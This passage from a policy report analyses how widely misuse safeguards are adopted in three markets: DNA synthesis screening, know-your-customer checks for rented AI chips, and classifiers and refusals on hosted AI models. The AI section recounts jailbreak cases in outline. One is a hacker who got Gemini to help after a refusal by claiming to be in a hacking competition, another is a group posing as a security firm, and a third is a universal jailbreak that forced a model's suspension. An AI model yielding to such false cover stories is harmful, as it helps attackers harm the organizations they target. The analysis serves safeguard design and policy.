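IFP's target of 80% coverage comes partly from a model that Sentinel Bio built in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has worked on preventing biological misuse for more than 25 years. IFP published an outline of it in June 2026. The model is a Markov chain, which means that a person moves between stages with a fixed probability for each move. It follows one intelligent attacker who wants to buy gene-length DNA by mail:

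1. Before the attacker contacts any provider, fear of getting caught may put them off, or the police may stop them.
2. The attacker chooses a provider. They get the DNA if they identify one that doesn't screen, if they land on one by luck, or if they choose one that screens but misses the order.
3. If the screening works, the provider may report the attacker to the police.
4. An attacker who is still free and still willing can try again.

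Steps 2 to 4 closely match the formula for protection, including the allowance for gaps that misusers can see. Step 1 is an addition. If a share $d$ of attackers drop out before they order anything, total protection becomes

$$d + (1-d)(1-v)P$$

where $v$ is again the chance that an attacker can pick out a provider without the safeguard. With $d$ at 0.2 and no visible gaps, protection at the 2030 targets rises from 56% to 65%.

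In the Sentinel Bio model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% barely reduces risk. Risk falls quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60%, and the reduction is meaningful at 70 to 80%. The study concludes that governments need to make screening mandatory, because slow voluntary growth would leave coverage too low for too long, but that they don't need to reach every provider.

The model is available only on request by email. The published outline lists the steps but not the probabilities, so a reader can't tell how sensitive the result is to any of them.

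According to the outline, the curve comes from varying deterrence and the chance of arrest together with coverage and effectiveness, which could account for much of the steepness. In the simpler formula with $e$ at 0.9, raising coverage from 20% to 80% increases protection from 2% to 20% if $s$ stays at 0.1. If $s$ also rises from 0.1 to 0.5, protection increases from 2% to 56%, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from the assumption about $s$. It's reasonable to think that people give up more easily when more providers screen, as film pirates did when more sites were blocked. But for DNA this is an assumption, and the interviews from 2023 suggest that a refused order seldom led to a police report.

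The 80% figure is "more of a target than a threshold", according to a footnote, and 75% coverage would already be much better than 30%, with 85% better still. The number was chosen to be ambitious and easy to hold people to. The target is a share of companies, so the IGSC's 80% of capacity doesn't meet it. Measured by number of firms, the market is still on the flat part of the curve, unless a great many providers screen without saying so.

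The paper also lists hidden coverage as a condition for the model's success, along with coverage and effectiveness. It compares this to LoJack, a car tracker that thieves couldn't see from the street.

### The American policy of November 2026

The United States has mostly used its research budget to get more suppliers to screen orders. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, describes a first attempt from April 2024. The framework made federal life sciences funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers declared their own compliance, and according to IFP, independent tests later showed that some who claimed to screen did it poorly. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

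The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. It takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main rules. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must put orders of 50 letters or more through screening verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

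NSTM-6 addresses two of the weaknesses that earlier research found. NIST will test suppliers and screening systems itself, which should make screening more effective. The organizations that run the screening must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so investigators are more likely to learn of refused orders. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

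*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, who took part in the influenza test, said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but saw a gap in the 50-letter minimum, because suppliers don't know what a customer has bought elsewhere. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without synthesizing its DNA from scratch.

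The policy's largest omission is that it binds federally funded buyers but not sellers. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A person planning an attack is unlikely to use a federal grant, so the rule affects that person only if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. Esvelt hopes they will. NTI thinks that suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may do so, but that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. The policy could therefore substantially raise the share of sales that are screened while hardly changing the share of firms that screen.

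It may not last, either, because a later administration can rewrite it and NIST's work depends on money that Congress has not yet guaranteed. Endy said the institute has a lot to do in a short time.

Benchtop synthesizers print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no provider sees the order. NSTM-6 requires new machines bought with federal money to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall points out that it doesn't apply to the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but doesn't require it. IFP says that few machines are in use so far and that the sequences they can make are getting longer. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody who worked full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

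### Public lists and hidden coverage

Grantees need to know which suppliers they may buy from under the rule. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department, together with the Department of Agriculture, will therefore keep a public list of Adherent Suppliers. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* already links to a list of providers that have attested to the 2024 framework.

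A list of the providers that screen weakens any protection that comes from attackers not knowing which ones do. Five months before NSTM-6, IFP had warned that naming these providers would show attackers which companies to avoid, even though it was a tempting way to reward screening commercially.

The size of the problem depends on how many companies screen without being on the list. Suppose that 80% of all providers screen and that three quarters of those are listed. An attacker who avoids the listed companies can still choose from 40% of providers, and half of those screen. Coverage against this attacker falls from 80% to 50%, and protection falls from 56% to 29%. Protection would fall to zero if every company that screens were listed.

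A list can still be worthwhile. In the same example, suppose that only 50% of providers would screen without the commercial reward of being listed. Then attackers who use the list face the same 50% coverage as before, and everyone else faces 80%. The list does harm when it leads few additional providers to screen, or when most of the people worth worrying about would think to check it, as someone capable of assembling a virus probably would.

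A law that applies to every supplier in a country reduces the conflict, because honest buyers no longer need a list of which domestic companies screen. An attacker has to assume that any provider there may check the order, even if some quietly break the law. The attacker can still look for a country without such a law. IFP argues that some providers in those countries screen voluntarily, so the attacker can't be sure whether a particular one does. This argument is reasonable for places where IGSC members operate, but weaker for countries where, according to IBBIS, researchers say their suppliers hardly screen at all.

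### Laws for the whole market

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening requirements beyond federal grantees. They are S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to merge them. NTI's version would require verified screening by every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whether or not the buyer has federal money. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. NTI is aiming for a combined law early in the next Congress.

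The bills have support from the industry they would regulate, which is unusual. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole domestic market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Its signatories included the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees industry support as a source of political momentum but lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, among the risks.

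Elsewhere, binding rules are still proposals. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require providers to screen orders and report suspicious ones, and require benchtop machines to have built-in screening. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would let the government approve and oversee providers, and make it an offence not to comply. A parliamentary committee reported on the bill in 2025. Zakaria and colleagues described both measures as proposals in June 2026.

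Britain has had detailed guidance since 2024, but companies don't have to follow it. The government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. IFP cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that a mandate there would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost. Such an estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a man-made pandemic and on how many attackers would order from abroad instead.

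National laws could cover a large part of the gene-length market, because its providers are concentrated in a few places. By IFP's count, 25% of them are in the United States, 11% in the European Union and 33% in China. If the American and European proposals became law and every local provider obeyed, they would cover about 36% of firms. That is still below the level at which gains become rapid in the Sentinel Bio model. A Chinese mandate would raise the total to about 69%. Reaching 80% would then require roughly a third of the providers in the rest of the world to screen too.

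Laws in large markets may reach further than this count suggests. Hopkins argues that American conditions for market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers. Berman makes a similar point about the European Union and China, but regards relying on market access as second best. She wants a binding international agreement because she thinks the system is only as strong as its weakest link. Market access gives a company a reason to screen only if it wants to export, so it gives no reason to a small provider that sells only in its home country, where no law requires screening.

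## Identity checks by cloud computing providers

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips that work together, and few companies can rent out that many. Checks by a handful of providers could therefore cover most of the market for very large jobs. The market for a customer who needs eight chips for a week is much more like the market for synthetic DNA, where buyers can choose among hundreds of companies.

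To rent computing power, which AI developers call "compute", a customer opens an account, chooses how many chips to use and for how long, and runs their own software on them over the internet. The provider bills for chip-hours and may know little about what the software does. Curl and Rozenshtein noted that most AI developers rely on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer firms called neoclouds specialize in renting out AI chips, and resellers rent capacity from a larger provider and rent it to their own customers.

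Criminals could use rented chips to break into computer networks or to run a model they have downloaded. The American government also worries that rival states will use rented chips to develop weapons and spy. Nearly all the evidence of displacement relates to this second concern, and in particular to Chinese companies that are not allowed to buy the most advanced American chips. These companies are unusual misusers because they are rich and patient and, until November 2026, generally broke no American law by renting. Their behaviour helps predict what persistent customers do after a refusal, but not what a casual fraudster does.

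### What a provider would have to check

Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out whose money they were handling. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed the same checks for rented AI chips in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested the idea, and Egan and Heim worked out how it could operate. If a customer's job passed a certain size, the provider would verify the customer's identity, look for signs of fraud and keep records. The provider would also report customers who matched the government's "high-risk" profiles, and the government could order it to refuse some of them.

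Egan and Heim would measure a job by its total number of arithmetic operations. A provider can calculate this from its billing records by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use and the speed of each chip, without looking at the customer's data or code. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations.

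Egan and Heim see an advantage in renting out computing power rather than selling chips. A seller can't recall an exported chip or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut them off at any time, even weeks into a job, whereas a DNA company can stop a dangerous order only before it ships.

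In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a similar scheme as a federal regulation. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would apply to American firms that let customers run their own software on rented machines. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and the IP addresses it connects from. The provider would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. Without this requirement, a barred company could rent machines through a new firm that was not itself barred.

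The provider would then verify these details, with or without documents, and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. It would need procedures for refusing, restricting or closing an account if it couldn't establish the customer's identity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run the same checks. A separate part of the rule covers reports to the government about training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

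The proposed rule requires identity checks for accounts of any size, even free trials, which makes it broader in this respect than Egan and Heim's scheme. But it exempts customers who are American and have only American owners, so it would do little about domestic criminals.

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill that would order the Commerce Department to require much the same identity checks, which suggests that the department hadn't finalized its own rule. The draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require providers to alert the intelligence agencies when a customer had links to certain foreign entities. The department would also tell Congress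 each year what percentage of cloud customers were such entities and how many of them had malicious intent. Those figures would be valuable because judging a safeguard's effectiveness requires some idea of how many harmful requests reach it.

By June, Gottheimer was sponsoring a milder measure with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would help firms that want to report misuse but fear the legal consequences, though it gives careless firms no reason to look for it. A general requirement that American cloud firms identify their customers seems to have remained a proposal throughout 2026.

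### Large and small jobs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations, probably a modest number for a leading model in late 2026, and to finish in 90 days. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training. Ninety days have about $7.8 \times 10^6$ seconds, so the number of chips needed is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{(4 \times 10^{14}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{6})} \approx 32{,}000$$

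At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the job costs about $140 million. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so they need to be in one data centre or in a few with very fast links. If each chip costs $30,000, the supplier has to spend about $1 billion on chips before it can accept the order.

At the same price, renting eight H100s for a week costs about $2,700 and provides around one fifty-thousandth of the operations in the larger job. Eight chips fit in a single server, so a very small firm can fill the order.

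The same set of adopting providers can give very different coverage for these two customers. In a hypothetical market of 200 rental firms, 10 could supply the 32,000-chip cluster. Eight of those 10 check their customers, and so do 12 of the other 190. Coverage by capability is therefore 80% for the large job (8 of 10 firms) and 10% for the small one (20 of 200). If safeguards stop 90% of the harmful requests they receive, and misusers give up half the time after a refusal, the formula gives protection of 56% for the large job and 5% for the small one.

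The number of firms in this example is invented. General cloud market shares are a poor substitute for a real count because they include storage and web hosting along with AI chips, and because a firm with high sales may not have 32,000 linked chips available.

The two customers probably also differ in how likely they are to try again after a refusal. Someone renting a large cluster has to negotiate a contract, so a refusal could delay them by months, while the small customer can open an account elsewhere the same afternoon. But anyone with $140 million for a project can also afford lawyers and front companies. If large customers nearly always try again after a refusal, 80% coverage gives only 20% protection.

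If identity checks apply only above a size threshold, they miss every job below it, however many providers take part. Customers can avoid the checks by splitting a large job between several providers, none of which sees the total. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government to limit evasion. Splitting works poorly for training one large model, because data moves slowly between distant chips, but it works well for jobs that divide into independent parts, such as running a finished model for many users.

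A lower threshold would catch more of these customers but also inconvenience a larger number of honest ones. The cost of checks may be less of an obstacle for cloud providers than for DNA companies. Even the $14 that IFP cites for manually checking a DNA customer would be about 0.5% of the $2,700 order. But tracing the owners of a foreign company takes longer than confirming that a scientist works at a university.

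### Where Chinese companies went for chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Renting them stayed legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export under its rules. BIS confirmed this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

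Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries in any country, so setting up a subsidiary abroad would not be enough to get around the sales restriction. BIS repeated this requirement in May 2026, after the withdrawal of another rule had left some doubt (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the same subsidiary, or directly to its parent in China.

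In November 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* described giant data centres in Malaysia that had become a major source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes the article and adds that the American government had chosen most of the system described there. The government had reasons to tolerate it. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that developers who rent American technology have less incentive to build their own, and that cloud access gives the United States a way to limit what they do.

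The rentals are well documented, but nobody has shown what share of the blocked purchases they replaced. Some of the companies might have rented chips even if they had been free to buy them. Still, the episode is a clear case of displacement from buying chips to renting them, because the restriction applied to owning chips and many customers only needed to use them.

Smuggling is the other main route, and the amount smuggled is much less certain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. All three work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the 32,000-chip cluster would need 45 megawatts, and 1.5 gigawatts would power 33 such clusters. Even if the estimate were ten times too high,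 the smuggled chips could train several large models at once.

Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first shipped them. The category also includes ordinary servers, which China may legally buy. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contain AI chips because those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. They estimate the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The prices are fairly persuasive evidence that restricted machines are reaching China, but they can't be used to calculate a precise total. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also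 draws on private sources that outsiders can't check.

Smuggled and rented chips are close substitutes for a company that wants computing power, but smuggled chips are harder for a government to control because nobody can cut them off or record who uses them. Closing the rental market could therefore reduce the total computing power that reaches China while making the rest harder to monitor.

### Control through the supply of chips

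BIS changed its approach to rentals in November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from getting around the sales restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates chip exports, not the cloud service itself. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership. This is close to the know-your-customer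 scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, but it looks only for links to particular countries, so it would not stop a criminal group without such links from renting the same chips.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The threshold applies to all the computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides to companies from the listed countries.

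With 760 H100s, the training job of $10^{26}$ operations would take about ten years instead of 90 days. A company could stay under the limit by renting 32,000 chips from 43 separate data centres, but it couldn't easily train one model on them without links between the data centres. The threshold therefore constrains the training of advanced models, the rule's main target, more than it constrains companies running many small experiments. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, but this could be hard to police because the same chips can also train other models.

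The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusual risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which matter less to an operator that doesn't plan to buy more chips.

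Sellers have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia's earlier limit was half of a customer's chips. A seller that is unsure how a data centre will use its chips may find it safer to refuse than to rely on the threshold.

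A control on the chip supply can cover many rental firms at once, whereas persuading 200 firms individually to check their customers would be slow. If nearly all of them depend on chips from one designer and its distributors, a condition on the chips applies even to firms that would never have adopted a safeguard voluntarily. DNA screening has no equally narrow point that most of the supply must pass through.

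Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. This suggests that some of the blocked demand has left the open rental market, since the price would have fallen less if Chinese companies had simply switched to other providers. But the price data cover only a month, other factors also affect the price, and customers who stopped renting may have turned to smugglers. Lower prices also make the chips cheaper for every other customer, including any with bad intentions.

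### Would stricter rules send customers abroad?

Cloud companies object that rules on American firms alone would drive customers to foreign rivals. Egan and Heim accepted a version of this argument in 2023, when they advised against banning all Chinese access to American clouds. They expected that American firms would lose market share under a ban while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. Similar complaints helped defeat the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and partner governments. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

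The objection is strongest for small jobs, where a customer has many foreign firms to choose from. An American provider could lose honest customers along with the misusers, with little gain in safety. But few foreign firms could run a 32,000-chip job, and most of those would need American-designed chips.

This dependence is the main reply to the objection. The November rule applies to data centres wherever they are and whoever owns them, so a foreign provider can't easily win Chinese customers by being less strict than an American one. The reply holds only while American chips are much better than the alternatives. If Chinese chips became good enough to train leading models, coverage by capability would fall.

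The government can also attach conditions to export licences. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how BIS reviews applications to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries, and verify KYC procedures, physical security and limits on remote access. Such conditions can constrain foreign cloud firms that are otherwise hard to regulate under American law. After delivery, however, the government depends largely on the buyer's honesty and its desire for future licences.

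Egan and Heim thought that a US-only scheme could have wide influence at first, because American firms dominate the market, but would need matching rules in other countries to last. So far the November rule relies more on pressuring other governments than on reaching agreements with them. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible consequences. Such threats may persuade a government to inspect its data centres, but they could also lead it to seek chips from another country. China has already threatened countermeasures.

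The weakest control may now be in the United States, because the new licence requirement applies to overseas data centres. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer that loses its chips in Malaysia might therefore try to replace them with American ones.

The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap by letting BIS regulate remote access directly, with licences and penalties, instead of working through the sale of chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm post *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from an AI policy institute, supports the aim but argues that the Senate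 text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Customers could move to any kind of service that a narrow definition left out.

The bill was still going through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and Nanos and colleagues described it as forthcoming on 4 December. Like the DNA screening bills, it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

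Until then, the difference in treatment could draw some Chinese customers towards American providers, the opposite of what the industry fears. Under Egan and Heim's argument for renting over selling, this might not be a bad result, since a provider in the United States can monitor a customer's use and end it on a day's notice. But the provider first has to know who the customer is, and the rule that would require it to find out has been pending since January 2024.

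## Misuse filters on hosted AI models

The provider of a hosted AI model receives every request, whereas a cloud company may know little about what its customers do with the chips they rent. The model provider can therefore refuse a request, pass it to a weaker model or keep it as evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI now combine several such safeguards against people who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But each company's safeguards cover only its own models, and a user who is refused can open an account with another provider in minutes.

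### The layers a provider can apply

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples of refusals, such as declining to give bomb-making instructions, or by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns that this training changes how a model behaves but not what it can do. A user may still get a harmful answer by rewording the request or giving it a false context, which is known as a jailbreak.

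Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. The Forum sees limits to this too, because much of the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines or defend computer networks. And a model can sometimes infer the missing parts from harmless material.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers while the main model is running. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced two products that used the same underlying model with different classifiers. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Anthropic worries that somebody could release such a copy without safeguards, which would add a provider that hasn't adopted them. Only a small group of approved users got Mythos 5, which didn't have the cybersecurity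 classifiers.

When a classifier in Fable 5 detected a request on one of these subjects, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system told the user. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks. Mythos 5 scored much higher on skills such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The classifiers remove the extra help that the stronger model could give, but this protects people only as long as misusers can't get the same help from another company.

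Account monitoring looks for patterns across requests. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to detect attacks spread over many requests. The records may be little use to police who learn of a crime months later, because Anthropic deletes nearly all of them after 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, lists automated detection, human review and investigations among the company's tools after launch. OpenAI thinks such monitoring may work better against influence operations than testing before release. The Takaichi campaign is evidence for this view.

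With verified access, the provider checks who users are and relaxes some filters for those with a good reason to do sensitive work.

Several layers of safeguards on one model stop more harmful requests than any single layer, though a convincing false story may get past more than one of them.

Improving filters at the adopting providers adds less protection across the market when coverage is lower. If misusers give up after half of refusals, raising filter effectiveness from 90% to 99% increases protection from 56% to 66% at 80% coverage, but only from 29% to 33% at 50% coverage. A misuser can also combine a strong guarded model with a weaker unguarded one, so separate safeguards do not simply add up.

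### How Fable 5's filters held up

Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for flaws in its classifiers in return for rewards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

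By mid-June, the American government had imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was back by the start of July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it had a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

The 99% figure describes one known technique that Anthropic had time to prepare for, so using it as the effectiveness figure in the formula would be a mistake. The tests before the launch had also gone well, but they didn't prevent the suspension. A provider needs to know how well its filters will work against methods it hasn't seen, and it can't learn that by testing known ones.

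Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This resembles the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, in which the time needed to evade safeguards deters some people. But if a misuser can find another adequate model faster than they can evade the filters, strengthening the filters further won't delay them any longer.

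### What Anthropic and OpenAI apply

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with broadly similar protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made Astra harder to jailbreak than its predecessor and trained it to refuse more often when a user has been flagged as possibly high risk.

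The public version of GPT-6 Astra handles defensive work such as secure code review but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give the advanced abilities to a group of testers first and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, according to its *Path to Astra*. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the American government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

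Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

| | Anthropic (Fable models) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Classifiers block most cybersecurity work or pass it to a weaker model | Trained refusals, with exploit creation blocked for ordinary users |
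| Biological misuse | Classifiers pass dual-use requests to a weaker model | Safeguards required before release at the High threshold |
| Monitoring | All traffic kept for 30 days | Automated detection, human review and investigations |
| Verified access | Programmes for cybersecurity and for life sciences | Selected testers, then Daybreak Blue |

For the most advanced capabilities, filters at one or two companies may cover the whole market. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that was right, Anthropic was the only supplier of those capabilities in August 2026, and its filters gave 100% coverage by capability. Coverage would fall as soon as another company released an equally capable model without similar filters.

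Coverage by firms is harder to judge. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. A framework also doesn't guarantee protection. In the influenza test, nearly all the DNA companies that had promised to screen still shipped the fragments, and AI companies' promises could fail in the same way.

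### What misusers do after a refusal or a ban

When a model refuses a request, some misusers try the same model again with a more convincing cover story. In November 2025, Google described a hacker linked to China who had asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a compromised computer system. Gemini refused, but it gave useful answers after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. The same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organizations while pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them.

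These hackers lied to a leading model when they could have settled for one without safeguards. That suggests they found the leading models worth some extra effort, which is encouraging for providers that adopt safeguards and sell the best models. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, and the hackers may also have been using other models.

Other misusers, like the operator of the Takaichi campaign, seem to use several models at once. If one model refuses a request, they may not visibly switch, because they are already using others.

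None of this evidence shows how often refused users move elsewhere, because a provider sees only its own traffic. When a refused user stops sending requests, the provider can't tell whether they gave up, opened another account under a false name or went to a competitor. Threat reports therefore cover users who come back better than those who leave. OpenAI learned about the other models in the Takaichi case only because the operator came back with documents that mentioned them.

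The reports also miss most people who gave up after one refusal, since there is little to investigate. This makes displacement look more common than it is, while missing the people who left makes it look rarer. The published cases therefore can't show whether $s$, the chance that a misuser stops after a refusal, is closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

Providers could learn more by comparing their lists of banned users. If someone banned by one company turned up at another within days, that would be direct evidence of displacement. But rivals would have to share customer data, people who misuse models often hide their identities, and the comparison would miss anyone who had moved to a model running on their own computer.

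### When a rival has no safeguards

Under its clause on rivals, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and assess its effect on overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

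For its biology threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares the help a model gives with the tools that were available in 2021, so an unprotected model released by a rival in 2026 doesn't change the comparison. Without the clause, OpenAI would have to keep full safeguards on an ability that anyone could get elsewhere.

Keeping misuse filters would be hard to justify if they had stopped working, because they still inconvenience doctors and researchers after the misusers have moved to another model. Filters may also drive honest customers to a less careful provider, which reduces the share of sales that safeguards cover.

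The case against such clauses is that a second withdrawal can do nearly as much damage as the first. Suppose five providers sell equally good models, their safeguards block 90% of harmful requests, and misusers give up half the time after a refusal. When one provider drops its safeguards, protection falls from 82% to 56%. If a second provider then drops its own because the damage seems done, protection falls to 37%. The second withdrawal is harmless only if misusers already know which provider has no safeguards and can use it. That may be true of professional hackers, but it's less likely to be true of a teenager who uses whichever app is on his phone.

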